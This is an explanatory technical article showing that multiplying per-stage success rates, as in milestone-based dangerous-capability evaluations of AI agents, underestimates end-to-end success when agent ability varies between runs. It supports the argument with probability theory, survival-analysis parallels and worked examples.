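# Why multiplied stage success rates misjudge AI agents whose ability varies from run to run

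## What does multiplying stage success rates assume?

An AI agent is a language model together with software, called scaffolding, that lets it run commands, write code or browse the web over many steps. Before releasing a model, developers and outside evaluators test what such an agent could do if someone gave it a harmful goal, such as breaking into a company's network or setting up copies of itself on rented servers. These tasks are long, and the agent must complete their parts in order. In a network attack, for example, it has to get into the network before it can steal a password, and it needs the password to reach the target machine. Each part is a stage, which many evaluators call a milestone. A run is one attempt by an agent, and the end-to-end rate is the probability that a run started from the beginning passes every stage.

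The end-to-end success rate matters for safety decisions even when it is small. If an agent succeeds once in 400 tries, someone who makes a thousand separate attempts can expect two or three successes.

The direct way to measure the success rate is to run the whole task many times and count successes, but measuring a low rate takes many runs. If the true rate is 1 in 400, a hundred full runs have about a 78% chance of producing no successes, and an evaluator needs roughly 1,200 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one. At four hours per run, that is nearly 5,000 hours of agent time for a single task. A wholly incapable agent would also produce no successes in a hundred runs, and at 95% confidence that result excludes only rates above about 3%.

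### The milestone method

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a way round this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their milestone method measures each stage separately and multiplies:

1. Split the task into stages that a run must pass in a fixed order.
2. For each stage, put the agent into a state in which the earlier stages are already complete, and run it from there a set number of times. The DeepMind team used ten runs per stage and built the states from human-written solutions.
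3. Count the successes at each stage.
4. Turn each count into a probability distribution over that stage's true success rate. The team began with a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before any data. After s successes in n runs, Bayes' rule turns this into a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1, whose mean is (s + 1)/(n + 2).
5. Treat the stages' distributions as independent, derive from them a distribution for the product of the rates, and report the value below which 97.5% of it lies.

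Suppose an agent passes stage one in three runs out of ten and stage two in one run out of ten. Multiplying these proportions gives the multiplied estimate, 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) uses this product as a simplified form of the method. The Bayesian version has posterior means of 4/12 and 2/12, so its mean for the whole task is 1/18, or 5.6%. Its upper limit is about 17%, far above 3%, because ten runs reveal little about a rate.

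The method gives even a stage with no successes a distribution of success rates above zero, so it always returns a number. For one task on which an agent failed ten runs at each of four stages, the reported limit was below 1 in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that this limit is a quantile of a posterior distribution. Unlike a confidence limit, this Bayesian limit comes with no guarantee that the procedure errs at most 2.5% of the time whatever the true rate is.

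### What the method gains

Suppose an agent passes each stage of a two-stage task once in 20 tries, and that the stages are, for now, independent. Its end-to-end success rate is then 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400. Of a hundred full runs, about 95 end at stage one and yield no information about stage two. If the evaluator instead tests each stage separately a hundred times, they expect five successes at each, and the chance of seeing none at a given stage is under 1%.

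The multiplied estimate has a lower variance, which is the average squared distance of an estimate from its own average. When the true success rate is 1/400, or a quarter of a percentage point, the variance for a hundred full runs is (1/400)(399/400)/100, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. For the product of two proportions from a hundred trials each, it is about 0.26 × 10⁻⁵, about nine and a half times smaller. The typical error is about half a percentage point for full runs and about a sixth of a point for the multiplied estimate.

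That comparison assumes that two hundred stage trials use the same resources as a hundred full runs, which is fair if a failing run uses up its whole allowance of time. If failing runs stop at once, the same resources allow about 190 full runs, and the advantage shrinks to a factor of five, which is still large. Højmark and colleagues also prove more generally that when a task really consists of necessary stages, the product of stage rates estimated from N samples per stage never has a higher variance than the end-to-end rate from N full runs.

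Variance, though, measures only how tightly an estimate clusters around its own average. That average may not equal the end-to-end rate, and we need a little probability theory to see when it does.

### Some terms from probability

The *expectation* of a quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If each run succeeds with probability 1/400, the expected number of successes in 100 runs is 0.25, even though the actual number is always whole.

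A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event among only the cases where another event occurred. If 20 of 100 runs pass stage one, and 12 of those 20 also pass stage two, the estimated probability of passing stage two given a pass at stage one is 12/20, or 60%.

*Covariance* measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. It is the expectation of their product minus the product of their expectations. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the product of two stages' outcomes is 1 only when both succeed, so their covariance is the probability of passing both minus the product of their separate success rates. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fair coin. If an agent passes both stages on heads and fails both on tails, each stage has a success rate of 1/2 and the product is 1/4, but the agent passes both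 half the time, so the covariance is +1/4. If it instead passes only the first stage on heads and only the second on tails, the rates and their product are the same, but it never passes both, so the covariance is −1/4.

A *latent factor* is an unobserved property of a run, or of the instance it works on (one concrete version of a task, such as a particular codebase), that changes the chance of success at one or more stages. Two stages are *independent given a latent factor* if, for any fixed value of the factor, passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the other. Suppose half the codebases in a test are easy for an agent and half are hard, and the agent passes each of two stages 80% of the time on an easy codebase and 20% of the time on a hard one. If the stages are independent given the codebase's difficulty, the agent passes both 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time on easy codebases and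 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time on hard ones. Over all codebases, it passes each stage 50% of the time and both stages 34% of the time, the average of 64% and 4%. Multiplying the two overall rates gives only 25%, because it ignores that an agent that has passed stage one is probably working on an easy codebase and so is more likely to pass stage two.

### The chain rule

None of this makes multiplication wrong. For a task with k stages that a run must pass in order, the chain rule of probability reads:

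P(pass all stages) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2 | passed 1) × … × P(pass k | passed 1 to k − 1)

The vertical bar means "given". Lin and colleagues stress that this product is exact however strongly the stages depend on one another, as long as the conditional probabilities exist. Each factor after the first must be the success rate among *survivors*, the runs that have passed every earlier stage. In the codebase example, 80% of the runs that survive stage one are on easy codebases, so the survivors' success rate at stage two is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and 0.5 × 0.68 gives the correct 34%.

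Multiplying also assumes that the stages are the only way to finish the task. An agent may skip a stage, take the stages in another order or find a route the evaluator did not foresee, and the product misses these successes. Højmark and colleagues found that multiplied estimates were too low for most of their test tasks once they counted any correct final answer as a success. Lin and colleagues assume that one failed step makes the whole run fail, and they note that this does not hold for agents that reissue a failed query or change plan after a mistake. An evaluator can account for such retries by counting a stage as passed if the agent eventually passes it within a fixed allowance of steps, but the stage trials then need the same allowance that a full run would have had.

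### Where a stage trial starts

Stage trials can supply the factors of the chain rule only if they start from the right state. Evaluators choose that state in one of two ways. In a *prepared start*, the evaluator builds the state, typically from a human-written solution to the earlier stages, as the DeepMind team did. In an *inherited start*, the trial resumes from the saved state of a run that passed the earlier stages by itself.

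A saved state can include an agent's context as well as its files. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for training agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. When an attempt passes a milestone check, the system saves a snapshot of the workspace and the agent's context, including what it has done, what it has found out and which goals remain. Later attempts at the next milestone resume from both. The system does this to collect complete demonstrations for training, not to estimate success rates, but the same mechanism would also work for evaluation. Restoring the workspace alone would lose any plan the earlier run was following.

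The milestone method also differs in its choice of start from subset simulation, an older technique to which Højmark and colleagues relate it. Engineers use subset simulation to estimate the chance that a structure will fail. It splits that rare event into a series of more probable ones and draws its intermediate states from the conditional distribution, meaning the states that occur given that the earlier events have happened. The milestone method with prepared starts replaces that distribution with a single state chosen by a human.

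Multiplying stage success rates assumes that the success rate measured in separate trials of a stage equals the success rate among runs that reached that stage by themselves. When this is true, the chain rule applies and the method reduces variance without losing accuracy. Otherwise, more trials make the estimate more precise but don't correct its error.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a stricter assumption, which they call the transport assumption. Under it, the success rate measured from prepared states is at least as high as the agent's chance of success after every possible history, including whatever the agent remembers. They need this to bound the chance that an agent completes a task over a whole campaign of attempts. Equality on average is enough to estimate the success of a single run, but not to establish their bound. They state that the stage trials do not test the transport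 assumption.

One of their examples, with numbers added, shows how much this assumption can matter. Suppose that in the earlier task, with two stages and a rate of 1/20 at each, the agent finds an approach that carries it through both stages in one attempt out of 20, and in the other 19 it fails at whichever stage it faces. Trials from prepared starts still succeed 1 time in 20 at each stage, so a hundred trials per stage still give about five successes each, and the multiplied estimate is still 1/400. But the end-to-end rate is 1/20, twenty times higher. An evaluator looking only at separate stage trials would see the same kind of record as if the stages were unrelated.

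### Multiplied probabilities in 2025 and 2026

Some recent risk models also multiply stage probabilities, but take them from other sources. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits attacks into the tactics listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and multiplies the probabilities of success at each. Nine cybersecurity experts gave the estimates for one of its nine risk models, and language models acting as experts were also used to produce estimates at scale. The estimates were for the probability of success at each tactic given success at the one before, which is what the chain rule requires if success at one tactic presupposes success at all the earlier ones. But these estimates are judgements, and an expert who pictures an average attacker at each step, when only the better attackers get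 that far, substitutes the average attacker's success rate for theirs, as a prepared start does.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) define the probability of each phase of a cyberattack as conditional on all the earlier phases, and correctly note that multiplying these probabilities needs no further assumption. In the same passage they write that they neglect correlation between stages, which is hard to reconcile with their definition because probabilities conditional on earlier success already include that correlation. The correlation is lost only if the values entered for the phases aren't truly conditional. For one scenario, they took the phase values from a published model of a different attack, though they disclose this and leave the product out of their headline totals. For biological attacks, they condition each stage on the attacker's skill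 tier, which captures differences between tiers, so a competent team's advantage carries over from stage to stage. The product still omits differences among teams within a tier unless each stage's value describes the teams that succeeded at the earlier stages.

There is less evidence on evaluation practice. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues write in October 2026 that dangerous-capability evaluations often test agents from prepared states, but they reanalyse DeepMind's record from 2024. The factors in the two risk models come from elicitation and borrowed figures, so the models cannot show whether any developer or government institute multiplied rates from stage trials when it assessed a model in 2025 or 2026.

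## Why is the average of products different from the product of averages, and by how much?

Multiplying the average success rates of the stages can give an end-to-end rate that is far too low, even if every average is exactly right. In the codebase example, the product of two correct averages was 25%, but the true rate was 34%. With five stages and rarer successes, the estimate can be 1 in 5,000 when the true rate is 1 in 17.

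### A model of runs that differ

Suppose each run draws a value for a latent factor U at its start and keeps that value to the end. U might be the difficulty of the codebase or the quality of the plan the agent adopts in its first few steps, and it can combine several such properties. Assume that when U = u, the agent passes stage i with probability pᵢ(u) and the stage outcomes are independent.

Write E[ ] for the expectation over runs. A run with U = u passes all k stages with probability p₁(u) × p₂(u) × … × pₖ(u). Averaging this over all runs gives:

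end-to-end rate = E[p₁(U) × p₂(U) × … × pₖ(U)]

Separate trials of stage i draw a fresh value of U each time, so their success rate estimates E[pᵢ(U)]. With enough trials, the multiplied estimate approaches:

multiplied estimate = E[p₁(U)] × E[p₂(U)] × … × E[pₖ(U)]

The end-to-end rate multiplies the stage success probabilities within each run and then averages over runs. The multiplied estimate averages each stage over all runs and then multiplies. This is equivalent to drawing a new value of U at every stage, as if an agent that broke into an easy codebase had to continue in a different one chosen at random. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) uses the same expectation of a product for agents whose steps share a "session state", such as a website's personalised responses to one visitor.

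For two stages, the average of the products minus the product of the averages is E[p₁(U)p₂(U)] − E[p₁(U)]E[p₂(U)]. This is the covariance of the two probabilities, which is 0.09 in the codebase example. If a property that helps at one stage hurts at the next, the covariance can be negative, which makes the multiplied estimate too high. The rest of this section makes the simpler assumption that a run has the same success probability p at every stage, with mean m and variance v across runs. The covariance is then v, which is never negative, and the overall probability of passing both stages is m² + v.

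Statisticians often express this dependence as an *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, which is the correlation between two outcomes from the same run. Here it equals v/(m(1 − m)), the variance of p divided by the variance of a single pass-or-fail outcome. In the codebase example it is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. A formula that Lin and colleagues give for any two steps then simplifies, for equal stages, to a true rate of m² + ρm(1 − m). Dividing by m² gives the ratio of the true rate to the multiplied estimate:

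ratio for two stages = 1 + ρ(1 − m)/m

Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.1. If an agent passes each stage 90% of the time, the true rate is only about 1% higher than the product. If it passes each stage 1% of the time, the true rate is about 11 times the product. So a correlation this weak barely matters for a reliable agent, but it makes the product far too low for the rare successes that dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to measure.

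### Why variation raises the rate

If k stages share a success probability p that varies from run to run, the end-to-end rate is E[pᵏ] and the multiplied estimate is mᵏ, where m is the average of p. *Jensen's inequality* states that the average value of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. A function is convex if the straight line joining any two points on its curve never falls below the curve. For two or more stages, pᵏ is convex between 0 and 1, so the end-to-end rate is at least the multiplied estimate.

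Suppose an agent's success rate p at each of five stages is 0.9 in one run out of ten and 0.1 in the other nine. The chance of passing all five stages is p⁵, which is 0.59 when p = 0.9 and 0.00001 when p = 0.1, so the average over runs is about 0.059. The average p is 0.18, so multiplying the averages gives 0.18⁵, or about 0.00019. On a graph of p⁵, the straight line joining the points at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 has a height of 0.059 at p = 0.18. The curve is far below that line because p⁵ stays close to zero for small p and climbs steeply only when p is large. Multiplying averages treats every run as if its p were 0.18, which slightly raises the chance of success for nine runs in ten but removes almost all of it for the tenth.

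The general proof uses the tangent to the curve at the mean. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangents, so for every run:

pᵏ ≥ mᵏ + k mᵏ⁻¹(p − m)

Averaging both sides over runs removes the last term, because p − m averages to zero, and leaves E[pᵏ] ≥ mᵏ. With two or more stages, the two sides are equal only if every run has the same p. The direction of the error therefore doesn't depend on how ability is distributed, as long as p is the same at every stage within a run.

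### Five stages worked through

If 10% of runs are able (p = 0.9 at each stage) and the rest are weak (p = 0.1), every stage has an average success rate of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Multiplying this rate across five stages gives 0.18⁵ = 0.019%, or about 1 in 5,300. The true end-to-end rate is 0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.1⁵ = 5.9%, about 310 times higher. Nearly all the successes come from able runs, since only about 1 in 100,000 weak runs finishes.

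Following 10,000 runs through the stages shows how the two numbers come apart.

| Stage | Able runs entering | Weak runs entering | Success rate among entering runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 900 | 900 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 810 | 90 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 729 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 656 | 1 | 0.90 |

About 590 able runs finish, and almost certainly no weak ones. Stage one removes nine in ten weak runs but only one in ten able runs, so the survivors are half able and half weak. The survivors are 90% able after stage two and almost 99% able after stage three. The chain rule multiplies each stage's success rate among the runs that enter it, and the product, calculated without rounding, is exactly the true 5.9%. Each run keeps the same ability from start to finish, and only the mixture of runs changes.

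A prepared start removes this information. When the evaluator places a new run at stage five, that run has a one in ten chance of being able, whereas nearly every run that gets there on its own is able. Measuring the early stages correctly doesn't solve the problem. If the evaluator used the survivors' rates for the first three stages and 0.18 for the last two, the estimate would be 0.24%, which is 25 times too low. Lin and colleagues prove an identity that divides the total error into one term per stage after the first. In this example, the term for stage five makes up about 80% of the total error.

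Their analysis also explains why late stages are so sensitive. The difference between a stage's success rate among survivors and its overall rate is the product of three quantities:

- the correlation between passing that stage and having passed all the earlier ones;
- the standard deviation of the stage's own pass-or-fail outcome;
- √((1 − R)/R), where R is the fraction of runs that passed all the earlier stages.

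The last of these grows as R falls. If a stage has an overall success rate of 0.18 and only 1% of runs reach it, a correlation of just 0.1 raises the success rate among the runs that reach it to about 0.56.

The uncertainty range in DeepMind's milestone method doesn't cover this error. If each of the five stages shows two successes in ten trials, close to what an evaluator should expect here, the method's 97.5% upper limit for the whole task is about half a percent, less than a tenth of the true rate. More trials would lower the limit towards 0.019%. Yet fifty full runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. An evaluator who believed the multiplied estimate would expect to need nearly 16,000 runs for the same chance, and so would probably not attempt full runs.

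### The same effect in survival analysis

Demographers have also studied this kind of selection. In 1979 James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard modeled a population in which each person has a fixed *frailty*, a number that multiplies the death rate of a standard person of the same age. Frail people tend to die earlier, so the survivors become less frail on average. The group's death rate therefore rises more slowly with age than any individual's.

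Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, begin with a case much like the able and weak runs. A population has two groups, each with a constant hazard rate, which is the death rate at each moment among those still alive. The first group is initially 80% of the population and has a hazard of 0.06 per unit of time, and the second has a hazard of 0.01. The hazard of the whole population starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 after 75 units of time, although nobody's own risk has fallen. They note that the rate at which released prisoners reoffend also falls with time since release. That fall could mean individuals become less likely to reoffend, but a fixed mixture of reformed and incorrigible people would produce it too.

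The idea has several independent origins. In *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, Vaupel and Yashin trace parts of it to Gini's 1924 work on differences in female fecundity and to a 1955 study of labour mobility by Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy, who divided workers into movers and stayers. They also restate the 1979 result that average frailty among survivors falls at a rate equal to the standard person's death rate multiplied by the variance of frailty among those still alive. Selection therefore slows as the survivors become more alike.

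Passing a stage selects runs in proportion to p, so the survivors' average p is E[p²]/E[p]. If p has mean m and variance v among the runs entering the stage, then E[p²] = m² + v, and the survivors' average is m + v/m. The success rate therefore rises by v/m from one stage to the next. In the five-stage example, the first rise is 0.0576/0.18 = 0.32, which takes the rate from 0.18 to 0.50. The last rise, from stage four to stage five, is less than 0.01, because almost every remaining run is able.

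A rising success rate among survivors does not prove selection. The later stages may be easier, or agents may do better as they learn about their target. Trials from prepared starts can test the first explanation, because an easier stage would also be easier for a randomly chosen run.

### How large the error can get

When runs differ only a little, a short formula is enough. Expand pᵏ around the mean and keep terms up to the square of p − m:

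pᵏ ≈ mᵏ + k mᵏ⁻¹(p − m) + (k(k − 1)/2) mᵏ⁻²(p − m)²

Averaging over runs removes the middle term and turns (p − m)² into v. Dividing by mᵏ then gives:

ratio ≈ 1 + (k(k − 1)/2) × v/m²

The formula is exact for two stages. For more stages, it shows only how the error starts to grow. The factor k(k − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of stages, so the formula gives five stages ten times the error of two, and ten stages 45 times. The other factor is the variance divided by the square of the mean, so a given amount of variation matters more when success is rare. When runs differ a lot, the formula greatly underestimates the error. For the able and weak runs, it gives a ratio of about 19, but the true ratio is about 310.

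The error is also limited. A run cannot pass all the stages more often than it passes any one of them, so the end-to-end rate is at most the lowest average stage rate. If all k stages have the same average rate m, the ratio of the end-to-end rate to the product of the stage rates is at most m/mᵏ. For five stages, this limit is 625 when the average rate is 0.2 and about 1.5 when it is 0.9. The ratio reaches the limit when some runs always pass every stage and the rest always fail every stage. The agent from the previous section whose one good approach worked at both stages is an example.

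Between these extremes, the size of the error depends on how p is distributed across runs. A common model for p is the Beta distribution. Here it describes real differences between runs, which more trials would not remove, whereas in the milestone method it describes the evaluator's uncertainty about one fixed rate. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b has mean a/(a + b) and intraclass correlation 1/(a + b + 1). It can be bell-shaped, or it can pile up near 0, near 1, or near both.

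This family makes selection easy to calculate. Its density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Selecting runs in proportion to p multiplies the density by p, which gives a Beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and b. After j stages the survivors therefore have parameters a + j and b, and their success rate at the next stage is (a + j)/(a + b + j). Multiplying these rates, as the chain rule requires, gives:

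E[pᵏ] = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

The table compares the Beta(0.8, 3.2) distribution, which has mean 0.2 and intraclass correlation 0.2, with Beta(17.1, 1.9), which has mean 0.9 and intraclass correlation 0.05.

| Stages | True rate, mean 0.2 | Product, mean 0.2 | Ratio | True rate, mean 0.9 | Product, mean 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2% | 4.0% | 1.8 | 81.5% | 81.0% | 1.01 |
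| 3 | 3.4% | 0.80% | 4.2 | 74.1% | 72.9% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.032% | 34 | 62.1% | 59.0% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.19% | 0.00001% | about 18,000 | 42.4% | 34.9% | 1.22 |

Multiplying is a reasonable approximation for the agent that usually succeeds, even over ten stages, but it is already poor at three stages for the agent that usually fails. At ten stages, the product for the agent that usually fails is about 1 in 10 million, while the true rate is about 1 in 500. Only about 8% of this agent's runs have a p above one half, but they produce about four fifths of its five-stage successes.

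Beyond two stages, the error depends on more than the mean and variance. The able and weak runs together have a mean of 0.18 and a variance of 0.0576. Over five stages, their end-to-end rate is 5.9%, while a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance gives 3.2%. Over 50 stages, the Beta distribution gives the higher rate, about 0.18% compared with 0.05%. Vaupel and Yashin found a similar sensitivity to the distribution's shape when they compared two frailty distributions, both with mean 1 and variance 1. When 5% of the population is still alive, average frailty among the survivors has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value under the gamma distribution, but only to about a quarter under the log-normal. The rarer survival is, the more it depends on the extreme end of the distribution, where stage trials provide the least information.

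*How to Project Customer Retention* (Fader and Hardie, 2007) tests the Beta model on real customer data. It assumes that each subscriber has the same chance of renewing every year and that this chance varies between subscribers according to a Beta distribution. Renewing for twelve years is then mathematically the same as passing twelve stages. In one of the paper's two groups of customers, 63.1% renewed after the first year and 17.3% were still subscribed after twelve. Raising the first-year rate to the twelfth power gives 0.4%, so the actual figure was about 43 times as high. The yearly renewal rate among remaining customers rose from 63% to about 95%.

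Fader and Hardie fitted their model to the first seven years of data and projected to year twelve. It overestimated survival by 2% for that group and by 4% for the other, while an exponential curve fitted to the same years underestimated it by 54% and 30%. This is strong evidence that the model predicts well, but weaker evidence for its explanation, because customers might also become more loyal with time, and the number who remain each year cannot separate the two causes. Fader and Hardie accept this risk deliberately, starting from the simplest assumptions and adding others only if the model fails.

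### How success falls as stages are added

The multiplied estimate falls exponentially, since each additional stage multiplies it by the same number, m. The end-to-end rate under a Beta distribution falls much more slowly. This is because the failure rate at stage k, among runs that reach it, is b/(a + b + k − 1), which shrinks towards zero as k grows. For large k, E[pᵏ] is approximately a constant times k⁻ᵇ, which is a *power law*. With b = 3.2, doubling an already large k divides the end-to-end rate by about 9. Doubling k squares the multiplied estimate, which divides it by a factor that grows without limit as k grows.

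Ding and Wang correctly note in a lemma that positive correlation between steps can raise the success rate above the product of averages. They also claim that success still falls exponentially with the number of steps whenever the probability of drawing a session certain to succeed at every step is zero. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1, or Beta(1, 1), for a session's per-step success rate p is a counterexample. The probability that p is exactly 1 is zero, yet the success rate over k steps is E[pᵏ] = 1/(k + 1). This is 10% after 9 steps and 1% after 99, whereas exponential decay from the same average of 0.5 would give 0.2% after 9.

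The lemma needs a stronger condition, which is that every run's p is at most some ceiling c below 1. Then E[pᵏ] is at most cᵏ, and success falls exponentially. The able and weak runs satisfy this condition with c = 0.9, so after the first few stages the success rate falls by about 10% per stage, while the product of averages falls by 82% per stage. Real agents and environments probably have some minimum failure rate, so exponential decay may eventually return. But if the most reliable runs fail only once in 10,000 stages, the decay over a task's 10 or 20 stages still looks like the power law.

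Ding and Wang use exponential decay to argue that developers should make online environments more predictable for agents. The error is small in their main example, a six-step purchase with a 90% success rate at each step. Multiplying the rates gives 53%, while the true rate would be 57% if the per-step rate varied from run to run according to Beta(17.1, 1.9). The error weakens their argument more when steps are less reliable and chains are longer.

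The shape of the decay also matters for forecasts based on task length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) studied results on 170 tasks of different lengths from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. He found that a model with a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fits the agents' success rates about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. Under this model, an agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord notes in a footnote that some tasks may be easier per minute than others, and that averaging over them would make success rates decline more slowly than an exponential curve, even if each task had a constant failure rate.

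The numbers Ord reports cannot distinguish these possibilities. The best agent in that data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks, so the ratio of the two lengths is 0.25. A single exponential curve predicts 0.32, which Ord considers close enough given the noise. If failure rates per minute were instead exponentially distributed across tasks, the success rate at length t would be 1/(1 + t/59), and the predicted ratio would be exactly 0.25. The two models differ little for tasks under an hour but widely for longer ones. For an eight-hour task, the single exponential curve predicts a success rate of 0.4%, and the model with varying failure rates predicts 11%.

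METR's human results depart more clearly from exponential decay. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggests that humans may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may combine people of different abilities, each with a constant failure rate.

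Averaging can also make published projections for agents decline slowly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and uses a geometric law to project success rates of 42% at 8 steps, 30% at 30 steps and 24% at 100 steps. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives 2%. The projections make sense if they average separate curves for agents or settings that differ in reliability, because the most reliable ones would account for most of the average on long tasks. If so, the average of 0.61 is a poor guide to how any particular agent will perform. That would support the paper's advice to measure reliability on one's own tasks, though the paper doesn't give this reason.

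Some measured success rates fall faster with task length than the geometric law predicts. A p that varies between runs but stays fixed within each run cannot explain this. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 episodes. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but it achieved 22.2%. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks, which implies 28.6% at twice the length, but it achieved 12.1%. The paper attributes such gaps to positive correlation between errors, because an agent that makes a wrong tool call tends to persist with it. Persistence can explain why agents fail to recover, but when every step has to succeed and the average success rates stay fixed, Jensen's inequality means that a shared ability makes long tasks more likely to succeed than the geometric law implies. The gaps must therefore have another cause.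 The steps of longer tasks may be harder, or agents may become less reliable as a run goes on.

By contrast, the average success rate across all ten models falls more slowly than multiplication predicts. It drops from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium tasks and 50.5% on long ones, while squaring 76.3% gives 58.2% and raising it to the fourth power gives 33.9%. Part of this slower decline comes from averaging, because the models differ in ability and the stronger ones contribute more of the successes on long tasks.

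## When is the multiplied estimate too low, and when is it too high?

If each run had a single success probability that applied at every stage, the multiplied estimate could never be too high, by Jensen's inequality. But stages call for different skills, and a run may be good at finding a weak spot in a network and bad at writing the code that exploits it. Each stage i therefore needs its own success probability pᵢ(U), where U is a latent factor that changes from run to run. Whether the multiplied estimate is too low or too high depends on how these probabilities vary together as U changes.

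### One ability that helps at every stage

The multiplied estimate is too low, or at best exact, when U is a single ability and a higher U never lowers the chance of success at any stage. This holds even if the stages differ in difficulty and ability matters a lot at one stage and hardly at all at another. It follows from *Chebyshev's association inequality*: if two functions never decrease as U rises, the average of their product is at least the product of their averages.

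The proof for two stages compares two runs. Let U and U′ be the abilities of two runs drawn independently. The more able run has at least as good a chance at both stages, so the differences between the runs at stage one and at stage two never have opposite signs:

(p₁(U) − p₁(U′)) × (p₂(U) − p₂(U′)) ≥ 0

Multiplying out gives four terms. The terms p₁(U)p₂(U) and p₁(U′)p₂(U′) follow one run through both stages, and each averages E[p₁(U)p₂(U)]. The other two have minus signs and combine one run's stage one with the other run's stage two. Since the runs are independent, each of these averages E[p₁(U)] × E[p₂(U)]. Averaging the whole expression therefore gives:

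2E[p₁(U)p₂(U)] − 2E[p₁(U)]E[p₂(U)] ≥ 0

So the end-to-end rate is at least the multiplied estimate. For a third stage, p₁(U)p₂(U) also rises with U, so the same inequality applies to that product and p₃(U). Repeating this step extends the result to any number of stages.

Suppose ability U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a run passes stage one with probability U and the harder stage two with probability U². The average stage rates are 1/2 and 1/3, so the multiplied estimate is 1/6, or 17%. The true rate of passing both stages is the average of U³, which is 25%. If stage two instead had a success rate of 1/3 for every run, the multiplied estimate would be exactly right, because variation that affects only one stage, however large, doesn't bias the estimate.

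The result also holds for several abilities, provided that they vary independently and none of them lowers the chance of success at any stage. It can fail if the abilities trade off. For example, if runs that are good at writing exploits tend to be bad at keeping track of stolen passwords, and each skill matters at a different stage, then a run that passes one stage is more likely to fail the other.

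### Why checking pairs of stages is not enough

With three or more stages, checking that no two are negatively correlated doesn't show whether the multiplied estimate is too low or too high, and it can miss the error completely.

The multiplied estimate can be too high even when every pair of stages is uncorrelated. Suppose an agent has a 1/2 chance of passing each of the first two stages, independently, and passes the third only when it has passed exactly one of them. The third stage then also has a success rate of 1/2. It is independent of each earlier stage taken alone, because whatever the result of one, the other differs from it half the time. The multiplied estimate is 1/8, but no run passes all three stages, because a run that passes the first two always fails the third.

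If Z instead succeeds exactly when X and Y agree, every pair is still uncorrelated, but the end-to-end rate is 1/4, twice the multiplied estimate. Lin and colleagues note that, in general, pairwise correlations do not determine the joint distribution of more than two steps. The association inequality doesn't apply to either example because Z neither consistently rises nor consistently falls as X and Y improve.

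A lemma by Ding and Wang has the same problem. They claim that when steps are negatively correlated, a chain's success rate is at most the product of the average step rates. This is true for two steps but can fail for three. Suppose 20% of sessions pass all three steps, 5% pass none, 25% pass only step one, 25% pass only step two, and 25% pass only step three. Each step then has a success rate of 45%. Any two steps both succeed in 20% of sessions, slightly less than the 20.25% expected under independence, so every pair is negatively correlated. Yet the chain succeeds in 20% of sessions, while the product of the step rates is 9.1%.

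The correlation that matters at each stage is between passing that stage and having passed all the earlier ones. If it is never negative, the multiplied estimate is never too high.

### The error as a sum over stages

The identity from Lin and colleagues that earlier divided the five-stage error by stage, their Proposition 2, makes this exact. For a task with T stages, let:

- pₖ be the success rate at stage k over all runs, including runs that would not have reached it by themselves;
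- Rₖ be the fraction of runs that pass stages 1 to k, so that R₀ = 1 and R_T is the end-to-end rate;
- qₖ be the success rate at stage k among survivors of the earlier stages;
- ρₖ be the correlation, over all runs, between passing stage k and having passed every earlier stage.

The error of the multiplied estimate is then:

R_T − p₁p₂…p_T = sum over k from 2 to T of (q₁…qₖ₋₁) × (qₖ − pₖ) × (pₖ₊₁…p_T)

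This follows from replacing each average rate p in the product with the corresponding q, one stage at a time from the first. The term for stage k is the change in the product when pₖ becomes qₖ. Stage one has no term because every run enters it, so q₁ = p₁. After the last replacement, the product is the exact probability of passing every stage, by the chain rule.

The second part of the proposition is the three-factor formula for each difference described earlier. In symbols, when pₖ and Rₖ₋₁ are both strictly between 0 and 1:

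qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁)

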